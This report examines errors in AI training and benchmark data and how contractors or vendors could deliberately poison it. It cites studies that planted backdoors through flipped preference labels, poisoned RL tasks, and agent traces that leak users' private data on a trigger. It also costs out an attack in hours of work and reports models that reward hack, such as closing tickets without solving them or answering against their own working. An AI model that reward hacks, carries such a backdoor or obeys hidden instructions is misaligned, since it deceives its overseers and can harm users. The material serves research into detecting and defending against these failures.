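Qualified people who do all their own work still make mistakes. A mathematician writes down the wrong answer, or a programmer tests for a detail that isn't in the instructions, and the grader then scores every attempt by that mistake. Vendors keep their training sets private, so outsiders cannot count these errors directly. The best substitute is audits of public benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models), because many benchmarks are built in much the same way as training data.

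### Benchmarks as a stand-in for training data

The resemblance is closest in programming. Barber and Denain describe a typical coding task for RL as a software project with a bug, plus tests that the repaired code must pass, and compare it to the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Scale built a harder benchmark of the same type, which Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe in *SWE-Bench Pro*. Scale took past changes from real software projects and had engineers set up a working copy of each project. People then wrote out the requirements and dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

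Judging vendors' data by benchmarks may make it look better than it is, because benchmark authors put their names on their work and anyone who downloads the tasks can report an error, whereas contractors are anonymous and often work against a timer.

They may also make it look worse. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro reuse tests that programmers wrote to check one particular change, while a vendor can write tests to fit the task. Labs also tend to drop tasks that no attempt passes, which removes many tasks whose tests are impossible to pass.

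Choosing hard questions raises the error rate in both benchmarks and training data, because a model is nearly always marked as failing a question whose answer key is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the buyer keeps only those that a leading model fails. If the model fails 20% of the 950 questions with correct keys and all 50 with wrong keys, 240 questions remain, and 21% of them have wrong keys, up from 5%. Katya's third project at Mercor selected tasks this way, since contributors had to write prompts the model would fail.

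### Audits of questions and answers

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all of them. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, and several AI models attempted the question. The team's own reviewers decided whether it was sound. For faulty questions that looked repairable, two independent groups of experts proposed corrections. The team kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

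Some of the 1,143 had correct answers and needed changes only to the worked solution. The models' scores allow a rough estimate of how many questions had a changed wording or answer. Gemini 3 Pro scored 7.8 points higher on the text-only questions after the corrections, and 29.9 points higher on those whose wording or answer had changed. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, those with a changed wording or answer make up about a quarter of the exam. Most of the other models' scores give a similar share.

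The researchers work for Alibaba, which develops models tested on this exam, but its Qwen model gained about as much as its rivals. A more serious concern is that the reviewers used models' answers to help decide which questions were suspect, so some corrections may favour answers that models already gave.

Among the maths questions that failed the first check, more had an unsound worked solution (66%) than a wrong final answer (37%). A lab can avoid the unsound steps by using only the final answer for grading, but not if it trains its model to imitate the whole solution.

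FrontierMath is probably closer to what labs buy, because expert mathematicians wrote its problems from scratch, other experts vetted them, and OpenAI funded the work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

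Easier questions seem to contain fewer errors. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, describes an audit of 15 Arabic test sets that removed 5.3% of the items. One answer key gave the number of NATO members as 15 instead of 32. The audit removed an item only if all three AI judges flagged it as faulty, so the true error rate is probably higher.

OpenAI released PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps of maths solutions as right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, estimates that about 20% of the labels are wrong.

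### Audits of programming tasks

OpenAI published the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after three software engineers had independently reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

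Those 82 tasks are about 16% of all 500, so at least that share is faulty. Some of the other 362 tasks are probably faulty too. Choosing tasks that a model often fails is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but it misses tests that accept wrong work.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for tests that accept wrong work. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong fixes for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ran them against the tests. At least one wrong fix passed on 14 tasks (28.5%). Rajan also sampled 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a set built for training. Of the 16 that gave a clear result, a wrong fix passed on four (25%).

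These samples are small. The true figure for R2E-Gym could plausibly be between 10% and 50%, and the 49 other tasks came from only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects. Rajan also found that 134 submitted models and agents did about 14 points better on the 14 tasks with loose tests than on the other 35, after allowing for how hard people had rated the tasks. But all 134 results depend on the same 49 tasks, so the 14 may be easier in some way the ratings didn't reflect.

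OpenAI had advised developers to switch to Scale's SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working under a researcher's supervision judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731), while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both counts could be low, because the other 445 tasks did not get the same scrutiny.

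OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks overall are broken, yet leading models were by then passing 80.3% of the benchmark, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Loose tests explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses or memory of the original code may explain others.

### Four kinds of error and what a model learns from them

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 contains the clearest public example of a wrong answer key. The correct answer to a geometry problem was 24 square centimetres, but training had given the model a higher reward for answering 48. In the transcript, the model repeatedly works out 24 but writes 48, remarks that a demon must have possessed it, and finally answers 48.

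Training could reinforce 48 only if the model wrote it at least once, perhaps by a slip such as doubling the correct answer. If only a few attempts gave 48, GRPO would reinforce them strongly and discourage all the others, including the correct ones. Anthropic traced the final answer to an internal feature that was already active while the model read the problem, which suggests that the model had memorised 48.

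Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems with wrong answer keys but did not see it in ordinary pilot use. It does not say who wrote the keys or how many were wrong. The case shows that wrong keys reach frontier training and that a model can learn to give an answer that contradicts its own working.

The second kind of error is a missing requirement. One task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a change to SymPy, a mathematics library, that fixed three faults in a function. The task describes only one fault, but the tests check all three. According to OpenAI, models often fix the described fault and then fail the tests. A lab that trained on this task would reward only attempts that made unrequested changes or relied on memory of the original code.

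Memory helps models solve flawed tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its auditors had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter from the software's release notes that the tests required but the task omitted.

A test is too narrow if it rejects correct work. Another task asks for a change to Pylint, a program that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show the types of variables. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a good solution that uses any other name fails immediately. The computing is wasted if every attempt fails, and if a few attempts guess the name, the model learns to prefer it.

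Scale knew about this problem, and Deng and colleagues listed the function names that the tests expected wherever they thought it mattered. OpenAI still found overly strict tests in SWE-Bench Pro. Programs that check maths answers also reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, which found that 38.5% were correct. Most of those had been rejected because of their language, formatting or notation.

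A test is too loose if it accepts wrong work, and training on such a test teaches models to reward hack. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which a model must find the general rule behind some labelled examples, but the grader checks only whether the model labels the examples correctly. After RL, models listed the labels one by one without finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

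This kind of reward hacking doesn't require an intention to cheat. A few early attempts happen to list labels, the checker passes them, and training makes listing more common. As more attempts use this shortcut, more earn full reward, so the model gains less and less from looking for the rule.

A language model that grades answers against a rubric can be too lenient as well. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the grader tended to accept any answer that began like reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

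### What buyers say about environments

People who buy RL environments for labs describe the same kinds of error. Auriel W, who has worked on RL for Google's Gemini, complained in a guest post for the newsletter Latent Space that vendors sell what amounts to broken software. She wrote that a bad environment can teach a model the wrong things and ruin a training run, and that she then has to throw the vendor's work away.

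One of her examples is a simulated sales database that sometimes returns figures that are several minutes old. The model acts sensibly on the old figures, gets a low score, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. In a customer support environment, the grader gives a reward when a ticket's status changes to "resolved", so the model learns to close tickets whether or not it has solved the customer's problem. A programming environment that checks only whether the tests pass can teach a model to copy the expected outputs into its code.

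Her rule of thumb is that if the environment itself fails in more than 5% of attempts, the lab should repair it before blaming the model. She doesn't say how many of the environments she has seen exceed that rate.

A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many vendors have an AI tool hastily write a buggy copy of a website, and that the result is "a large amount of useless bad environments". Another interviewee warned that a model may look up the solution online, or find it in a later version of the project that the environment's builder forgot to remove. Founders of environment companies mostly agreed that the work is difficult. One said that making a grader resistant to reward hacking takes many rounds of revision, and another said that experts are easier to find than to manage and check.

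These accounts come from people with direct experience of the data labs buy, and they match what the public audits found. They do not show how common the faults are, and buyers probably remember the worst environments best.

### Random errors in preference comparisons

A short calculation shows how far random slips distort preference data. Suppose a careful rater would prefer answer A with probability p, and a slip reverses the recorded choice with probability e. The record shows A if the rater preferred A and made no slip, or preferred B and did. The probability of recording A is therefore

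p(1 - e) + (1 - p)e = (1 - 2e)p + e

With p = 0.8 and e = 0.2, this comes to 0.68. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability P corresponds to a reward gap of ln(P/(1 - P)), so the estimated gap falls from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75.

| Careful raters who prefer A | True reward gap | Recorded share for A with 20% slips | Estimated reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
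| 80% | 1.39 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 77% | 1.21 |

A still ranks above B in every row, and would at any slip rate below 50%. But the largest gap shrinks the most, so an answer that nearly everyone considers terrible looks merely poor.

More data makes up for most of the damage. At this slip rate, A's recorded lead over an even split is only 60% of its true size, so the lab needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8 times, as many comparisons to detect a small lead equally well. However many comparisons the lab collects, the recorded share still settles at 68% instead of 80%. A lab that knows the slip rate can recover the true share by reversing the formula, which gives (0.68 - 0.2)/0.6 = 0.8.

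More data does not help if the errors push results in the same direction. In the earlier example, a fifth of raters always chose B, which lowered A's share from 60% to 48%. With 100 comparisons, A still comes out ahead by chance about a third of the time, but with 10,000, B comes out ahead almost every time, and the lab becomes more confident in the wrong ranking.

### Errors and reasonable disagreement

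An expert who has made an error will usually correct it once a colleague points it out. A reasonable disagreement would survive that conversation.

Some of the faults that auditors report are hard to classify. One question in Humanity's Last Exam is about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a second model accepts or rejects them. Test-takers must give the share of words the second model should accept if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 100%, because hardware can round the two calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. The original answer was reasonable for real machines, and adding "in theory" to the question would have removed the ambiguity.

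This kind of disagreement varies by field. Reviewers could not settle the answers to about two thirds to three quarters of the physics, engineering and humanities questions that failed the first check, but they could usually reach a verdict in mathematics and biology. Expert data for law or management may well resemble the humanities more than mathematics. If so, a single answer key would hide a lot of legitimate disagreement.

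Graders can also penalise reasonable answers when the answer key is too narrow. *Jais 3* mentions a question about Arab culture with three equally plausible options, only one of which the key accepts.

In preference comparisons, disagreement is useful information. If 60% of careful raters prefer one answer, a good reward model should give it only a slightly higher reward. A lab that deletes the other 40% as mistakes would train its reward model as if everyone agreed. But a lab can't distinguish disagreement from error using the counts alone. A recorded share of 68% for answer A could mean that 68% of raters prefer A and no choices were reversed, or that 80% prefer A and a fifth of the choices were reversed, by accident or on purpose.

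### What faulty graders do to training

If a pass-or-fail grader randomly passes a fraction *a* of wrong attempts and randomly fails a fraction *b* of right ones, the average difference in reward between right and wrong attempts shrinks to 1 - *a* - *b* times its proper size. If both fractions equal *e*, this is again 1 - 2*e*.

Some models learn well despite a lot of random error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model's score on a maths test rose from 5% to 72% even though the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. With correct rewards it reached 76%. But another model in the same study collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although the formula predicts slower learning at worst.

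Real errors in answer keys are rarely random in this sense, because a wrong key gives the same wrong reward every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured the harm from real human mistakes. They found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 items (62%) from BIRD, a set of questions that a model answers by writing a database query. Models trained on the original items were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. This is the best public evidence that honest human errors damage RL, though the error rate is far higher than a lab would knowingly accept.

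Zhu and Kang also rechecked earlier claims that models learn maths almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. About 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. After the researchers removed these, training only on wrong answers gave accuracy 8% to 10% lower than training on correct ones. When 10% of the answers were wrong, accuracy on one test was about 1.5% lower. A model had generated the wrong answers, so training on them rewarded mistakes it already tended to make.

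Errors that reward wrong work can do much more damage than errors that reject correct work. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with deliberately faulty graders. When the grader rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and then caught up. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word and stopped improving at 64% accuracy, compared with 86% under a sound grader.

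When the trigger word was "python", accuracy fell to under 1%. The model had started writing imitation code followed by invented results. Some of these graders made few mistakes at the start of training, and their error rate rose only as the model learned what triggered a reward. A lab that checks a grader on a sample of early attempts could therefore miss the flaw.

Loose tests sometimes do less harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on the same 250 programming tasks with two sets of tests, one averaging three tests per task and the other about 105. In the main experiment, the looser tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs. Yet on new tasks, the models trained with the looser tests scored only 0.2 points lower on average.

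The two results are compatible because Egashira and colleagues' models could earn a reward on every task with one trick, while Zhang's wrong programs were mostly ordinary mistakes that differed from task to task, leaving no general trick to learn. Zhang's models were also tiny by current standards and trained for only 400 steps, so a frontier model trained for longer may find shortcuts that they did not. For a lab, one flaw in a grader template that a vendor reuses across hundreds of tasks is therefore likely to be worse than hundreds of unrelated mistakes.

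## Deliberate poisoning by workers or vendors

Someone who wanted to damage a model could deliberately introduce the kinds of flaws that honest contractors introduce by accident. The damage they could do depends mostly on which part of the data they control.

### The attackers and their aims

A contractor who compares answers controls only which one is marked as better. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) consider this contractor arguably the most realistic attacker on preference data. A contractor who writes demonstrations or RL tasks has more power, because they choose the words the model trains on and can plant a trigger in them.

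A colluding group can poison more items than one person and outvote honest raters on some of them. One person may control all the accounts in such a group. One man told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. A vendor employee or an intruder in the vendor's systems may be able to see the whole dataset and alter items after the last reviewer has approved them.

A worker or vendor who poisons data may want to slant the model's opinions, for example in favour of a company's products, or, most crudely, just to make the model worse. Both change the model's answers to ordinary questions, so a lab's tests have some chance of revealing them. A backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when a trigger appears in the input, is much harder to find by testing because the lab doesn't know the trigger.

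### Sabotage in real projects

The clearest testimony about sabotage comes from the contractor who told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, and arithmetic supports that doubt. Suppose 80% of careful raters would prefer answer A, and one rater in 300 always picks the answer that most of the others reject. A's share falls to 79.7%, and the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 1.39 to 1.37. A lab would not notice a shift that small, and it would hardly change the model.

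This is one anonymous person's account, and it concerns bad ratings rather than a backdoor. Neither Cox nor the researchers who study poisoning report a confirmed case of anyone poisoning a frontier model through its human data. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a lab would have little reason to announce such a case and might not detect a well-made backdoor at all. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that adversaries could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that how feasible this is has been studied less than the feasibility of poisoning web pages. Without confirmed cases, nearly everything known about the effects comes from experiments in which researchers poisoned their own models.

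### Early experiments on human feedback

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a contractor who writes a harmful request, adds a secret word, and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. They used Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and about 42,500 real comparisons that Anthropic had published.

The reward model was easy to corrupt, and the finished language model was much harder. When trained on clean data, the reward model scored the harmless answer higher about 75% of the time. After the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them), that fell to about 44% when the secret word was present. The language model became reliably harmful in response to the secret word only when they poisoned about 5% of the data, though 3% was enough if they ran the RL stage twice or limited the attack to one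 topic, such as murder. In every case the model stayed about as safe as before on requests without the word.

Rando and Tramèr suggest that training on human feedback resists poisoning because it already has to tolerate a lot of disagreement among honest raters. Their setup favored the attacker in some ways, since the same person wrote the prompt and judged the answers, nobody checked the labels, and the poisoned prompts appeared again in the RL stage. Even so, they thought a 5% poisoning rate might be impractical.

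Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, studied an attacker who can only change labels. They flipped a carefully selected 5% of the labels in a public set of 330,000 comparisons to favour longer answers, since customers often pay for a model's output by length. LLaMA-7B trained on the altered labels gave a longer answer than the clean model to 73% of test prompts, and its average answer grew by about a third. When they instead picked the 5% at random from comparisons that a shorter answer had won, it gave a longer answer to 57%. The careful selection also kept the model safer than random flipping did, which would make the attack harder to notice. But it required scoring the dataset with a clean reward model, which a vendor employee might manage and an ordinary rater could not.

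Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to slant a model's opinions without any trigger. They added comparisons in which the winning answer praised or criticised a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees. In one dataset, adding 4.6% more comparisons raised the rate at which the reward model preferred the slanted answer to the original best answer from 22% to 88%. In a larger dataset, adding only 1% raised the rate from an already high 65% to 90%.

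In most of the experiments, one round of training against the poisoned reward model at least doubled the frequency of slanted answers. The language models were Google's FLAN-T5 models, which are small and old by current standards. Training the reward model and the language model on separate data weakened the attack.

### The fewest labels an attacker must flip

More recent work asks how cheaply an attacker could get the same result. Kusaka and colleagues start from the fact that a reward model describes each answer by a list of numbers, its features. Let d_i be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison i, and let θ_i be the share of raters who choose the first. If the features stay fixed during training, the fitted reward model depends on the labels only through the sum

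θ_1 × d_1 + θ_2 × d_2 + ... + θ_N × d_N

When there are many more comparisons than features, many sets of labels produce the same sum and therefore the same reward model. An attacker who has planned one set of label flips can search for a smaller set that has the same effect.

The researchers applied this to the 5% attack from *RLHFPoison*. They needed 8% to 13% fewer flips on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, and 20% to 30% fewer on one of about 161,000. They needed just as many flips on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, which was smaller than the number of features in the models. They trained the whole model in these tests, so the features changed and the match was only approximate. In one model, the attack with fewer flips lengthened answers by 27% instead of 55%.

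Even with the largest reduction, the attacker must flip about 5,600 of 161,000 labels, and needs the whole labelled dataset to choose which ones. The method therefore helps a dishonest vendor employee or an intruder much more than a contractor, who sees only their own tasks. Researchers are also working on training methods that resist flipped labels, as in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026).

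### Poisoned RL tasks

An attacker who writes tasks may need far fewer items. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) poisoned reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. They did not change the checking program, but added 200 poisoned tasks to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science and programming. Each poisoned task combined a harmful request with an ordinary problem so that the model tended to earn the reward only when it also complied with the request, and training then reinforced compliance.

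The experiment covered five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, the models gave harmful answers to 9% to 25% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. After training, they did so for 60% to 76%. Without the trigger, they were about as safe as models trained on clean data, and they scored about as well on ordinary tasks.

Guo and colleagues conclude that 200 tasks are enough whatever the size of the dataset. Their training sets were all fairly small, so the evidence is stronger for 10,000 tasks than for a million. In their comparison of training methods, supervised fine-tuning needed only about 50 poisoned examples for a similar effect but damaged the model's general performance, while human feedback was the hardest to poison.

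The researchers acknowledge that the attack's trigger is easier to detect than a single word because it is a long set of instructions. A reviewer who opened one of the poisoned mathematics tasks would also find a harmful request, which would be hard to explain.

### Poisoned agent traces

Poisoned traces can look much more ordinary. A trace records what an AI agent saw and did at each step of a task, and labs use traces to teach agents by imitation. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) modelled an attacker who poses as a data provider and supplies traces in which the agent sends the user's private information to an outside server when a trigger appears.

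Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 traces of customer service work. With 40 poisoned traces, the agent never leaked anything. With 80 it leaked in 1% of tasks, and with 100 it leaked in 97%. A lab could therefore test a model trained on part of a batch, find nothing wrong, and still get a working backdoor when it trains on the full batch.

The researchers then gave a poisoned model further RL on 200 clean tasks. Its success at ordinary tasks rose from 35% to 45%, while the leak rate stayed above 99%. This training did not discourage the leak, because the trigger never appeared in it and the reward depended only on completing the task, which an agent can do while leaking data.

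Boisvert and colleagues also tested a less direct attack. Developers often have a strong model explore websites or use software tools, then train a smaller model on its traces. The researchers hid instructions in what the strong model read, and the smaller model learned to obey them. An attacker who controlled one page or tool in a vendor's training environment could therefore poison the data without editing the dataset directly. The attack worked in a web experiment even though other models discarded low-quality traces before training.

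### Poisoned reasoning

An attacker can also hide poisoned data in the reasoning of worked solutions, because honest reasoning often contains detours and a reviewer may check only the answer. In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) left the questions and final answers correct and changed only the reasoning between them. The poisoned reasoning started on one problem, then switched to the solution of a different problem after a claim that the two were equivalent.

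A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters learned to switch to another problem while reasoning, but seldom let this affect its final answer. At the highest poisoning dose, it switched in 64% of its reasoning on the targeted questions, yet only 14% of its final answers followed the switch. The paper attributes this to the model often noticing the inconsistency and correcting itself, and to its having learned to associate the false logic with the thinking section, so that it returned to its usual logic when it began the answer.

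This is good news for a lab that buys worked solutions, but only for this kind of attack. Foerster and colleagues taught the model something false about mathematics, a subject it already knew well from pretraining. An attacker who poisoned the answers too, or chose a subject the model knew less about, might succeed more easily.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which clean data strengthened the effect of poisoned data, rather than weakening it as one would expect.

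Researchers told a model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, the copy answered 72% of questions from Michael in German and none from anybody else. Extra training on the 5,000 lists alone did not produce the effect.

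Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). Trained on those alone, the model attributes the German to the task, so the habit doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean examples show the same task without any German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. A simple regression model gives the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out:

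L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants c and a represent how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the trigger and to the task, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (c = 1,500 and a = 50), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76%. With 500 poisoned examples and the same clean data, the result is 25%. In the experiment, the model also began to learn the behaviour at about 500 poisoned examples.

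The effect also occurs with data closer to what labs buy. The researchers trained the model on 970 examples and varied how many showed reward hacking under an instruction that asked for it. When all of them did, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of test questions asked under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% showed reward hacking and the rest were clean answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%.

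A lab that checks a vendor's batch for safety by training a small model on that batch alone could therefore miss the danger. An ablation within the full training mixture is a better test, but it would reveal the backdoor only if a test question contained the trigger.

### A fixed number or a percentage

Experimental results seem to conflict on whether an attacker must poison a certain share of the data or a fixed number of items. The strongest evidence for a fixed number comes from Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding to the training text a small number of documents in which gibberish followed a trigger. With 250 such documents, every model learned to write gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on more than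 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what vendors supply. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. Tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave similar results.

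A fixed number of poisoned examples is enough when the trigger is rare. Clean data almost never contains the trigger, so it provides almost no counterexamples. The model only has to see the trigger paired with the target behavior often enough to learn the link, which Souly and colleagues suspect takes a certain number of training updates.

An attacker who wants to change the model's ordinary behaviour must supply a certain percentage of the data, because the clean data covers the same situations and trains the model in the opposite direction. Suppose 60% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B, and attackers supply a share f of the ratings and always choose B. B wins a majority when 0.6 × (1 - f) is less than 0.5, so f has to exceed one sixth. That is 167 ratings in 1,000, or about 167,000 in a million.

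*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives a more general result for a simplified version of direct preference optimisation. In this version, flipping one label always pushes the model by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips, where G is how strongly the clean data pulls the model away from the attacker's target and β is a training setting that scales the effect of each comparison. G is the combined pull of all the comparisons, so both G and the minimum number of flips generally grow in proportion to the dataset. The paper also cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that the same holds for attackers who add new comparisons.

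Rando and Tramèr's backdoor had a rare trigger and still seemed to need about 5% of the data to be poisoned. A few hundred poisoned comparisons corrupted the reward model, but RL then had to transfer the behaviour to the language model. During RL, the trigger appears only in the poisoned share of prompts, and the model earns the higher reward only if it happens to write a harmful answer. Two rounds of RL at 3% produced a weaker backdoor than one round at 5%, even though the two rounds included more poisoned prompts in total, so the share seems to matter. But Rando and Tramèr used only one dataset size, so their result doesn't show whether a dataset ten times as large would need ten times as many poisoned comparisons.

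### How many hours an attack takes

Whether one person could carry out an attack depends largely on whether it requires a fixed number of poisoned items or a percentage of the dataset. The times per item in the table below are assumptions, and the last column uses the median of 29 paid hours a week from the American union survey.

| Attack | Items to poison | Time per item | Total hours | Weeks for one person |
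|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor through comparisons, 5% of 500,000 | 25,000 | 10 minutes | 4,170 | 144 |
| The same, if the number in Rando and Tramèr's dataset is enough | 2,130 | 10 minutes | 355 | 12 |
| Backdoor through RL tasks | 200 | 3 hours | 600 | 21 |
| Backdoor through agent traces | 100 | 1 hour | 100 | 3 to 4 |

A single rater is unlikely to spend 144 weeks rating answers for one project, but forty accounts under one manager could do the same work in less than four weeks if the vendor assigned them enough of it. A vendor employee or an intruder who can edit the database could change 25,000 labels in seconds.

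One determined contractor could write 200 RL tasks in about five months, or 100 traces in a month. At the median advertised rate of $50 an hour, the vendor would pay the attacker $30,000 for 600 hours of work. A chatbot could shorten the job considerably.

Project size may be a bigger obstacle. If 500 contractors share 10,000 tasks, each writes 20 on average, so someone who submitted 200 would stand out. Projects can also stop without warning. A lone contractor could therefore plausibly attempt a backdoor through demonstrations, traces or a small set of RL tasks, but changing the general opinions of a model trained on hundreds of thousands of comparisons would take a group or someone inside the vendor.

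### From small open models to production

The largest model in the fine-tuning experiments had 32 billion parameters, and frontier models are probably much larger. Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. In Boisvert and colleagues' tests, 200 poisoned traces made a model with 3 billion parameters leak data in 47% of tasks. Models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters leaked data in more than 99%.

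Further training is a more serious obstacle for the attacker, because a lab usually puts a model through several more stages after any given batch of data. The evidence on whether this removes a backdoor is mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor from an earlier fine-tuning stage. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning only weakened a backdoor in coding agents, lowering its success rate from 100% to 40% in a model with 7 billion parameters and 49% in one with 3 billion. After clean RL, the rates were 44% and 55%. A version built to persist ended at 81% and 74%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted in 0.1% of the pretraining data survived three stages of clean training in models with 1.7 and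 4 billion parameters, and was stronger in larger models.

The results probably differ because the later training covered different behavior. In the first of these studies, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the later stage trained it on exactly such requests. The agents were later trained to complete tasks, and a backdoor need not interfere with that, as with the leaking customer service agent. If this is right, safety training may remove a crude jailbreak backdoor but miss one that makes an agent misuse a tool in rare circumstances.

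Review would stop some attacks. If three randomly chosen raters judge each pair of answers and 5% of raters are attackers, the attackers hold a majority on only 0.7% of pairs, though they also tip some pairs on which honest raters disagree. They would have to make up about 13.5% of raters to hold a majority on 5% of pairs. But an RL task or a trace may have only one author and one reviewer, who might be in a hurry. Automated screening helped little in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, where four models built to flag unsafe content each caught fewer than 8% of the traces an attacker had poisoned directly.

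A real attacker would also know much less than the researchers did. Contractors often don't know which lab they are working for, what other data it will mix with theirs, or which items it will discard. They can't test the attack on the real model before its release, and have little idea whether 40 poisoned traces would be enough or whether they need 100. A vendor employee would know more about what the lab ordered, but not what it does with the data. None of these experiments put poisoned items through a vendor's review and a lab's filtering and then trained a frontier model on them, so the chance of such an attack succeeding remains unmeasured.

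## Security failures at vendors and on feedback platforms

A would-be poisoner can learn from leaked project files what vendors normally keep from contractors, such as who the customer is and exactly what reviewers look for. But a leak doesn't change any data by itself, so evidence that outsiders read a vendor's files doesn't show that they corrupted a model.

### How a security failure can lead to bad data

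People who can read a project's files can imitate good work more easily. Suppose a vendor tests raters with 20 gold questions, each a choice between two answers, and requires at least 16 correct. Someone who clicks at random has a 0.6% chance of passing, but with a leaked answer list they would always pass and could then click at random on the real tasks. A leaked guide for reviewers would similarly help contractors hide their use of AI.

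A leak can also make good tasks less useful. If stolen problems and solutions reach the public web, later models may be pretrained on them, and RL on those tasks will then partly reward recalling the solutions. Account dealers could also use stolen identity documents.

People who can edit the files can do more damage. Changing a few hundred finished items might be enough to plant a backdoor. Changing the instructions could also do harm, because honest contractors would follow them. Suppose 500 contractors each make 30 comparisons a day, and an intruder adds a line telling them to choose the longer answer when in doubt. After two days the project has 30,000 comparisons made under the false rule, with errors that all favour longer answers. The intruder would risk detection, though, because everyone on the project can read the new line and a supervisor might well ask who wrote it.

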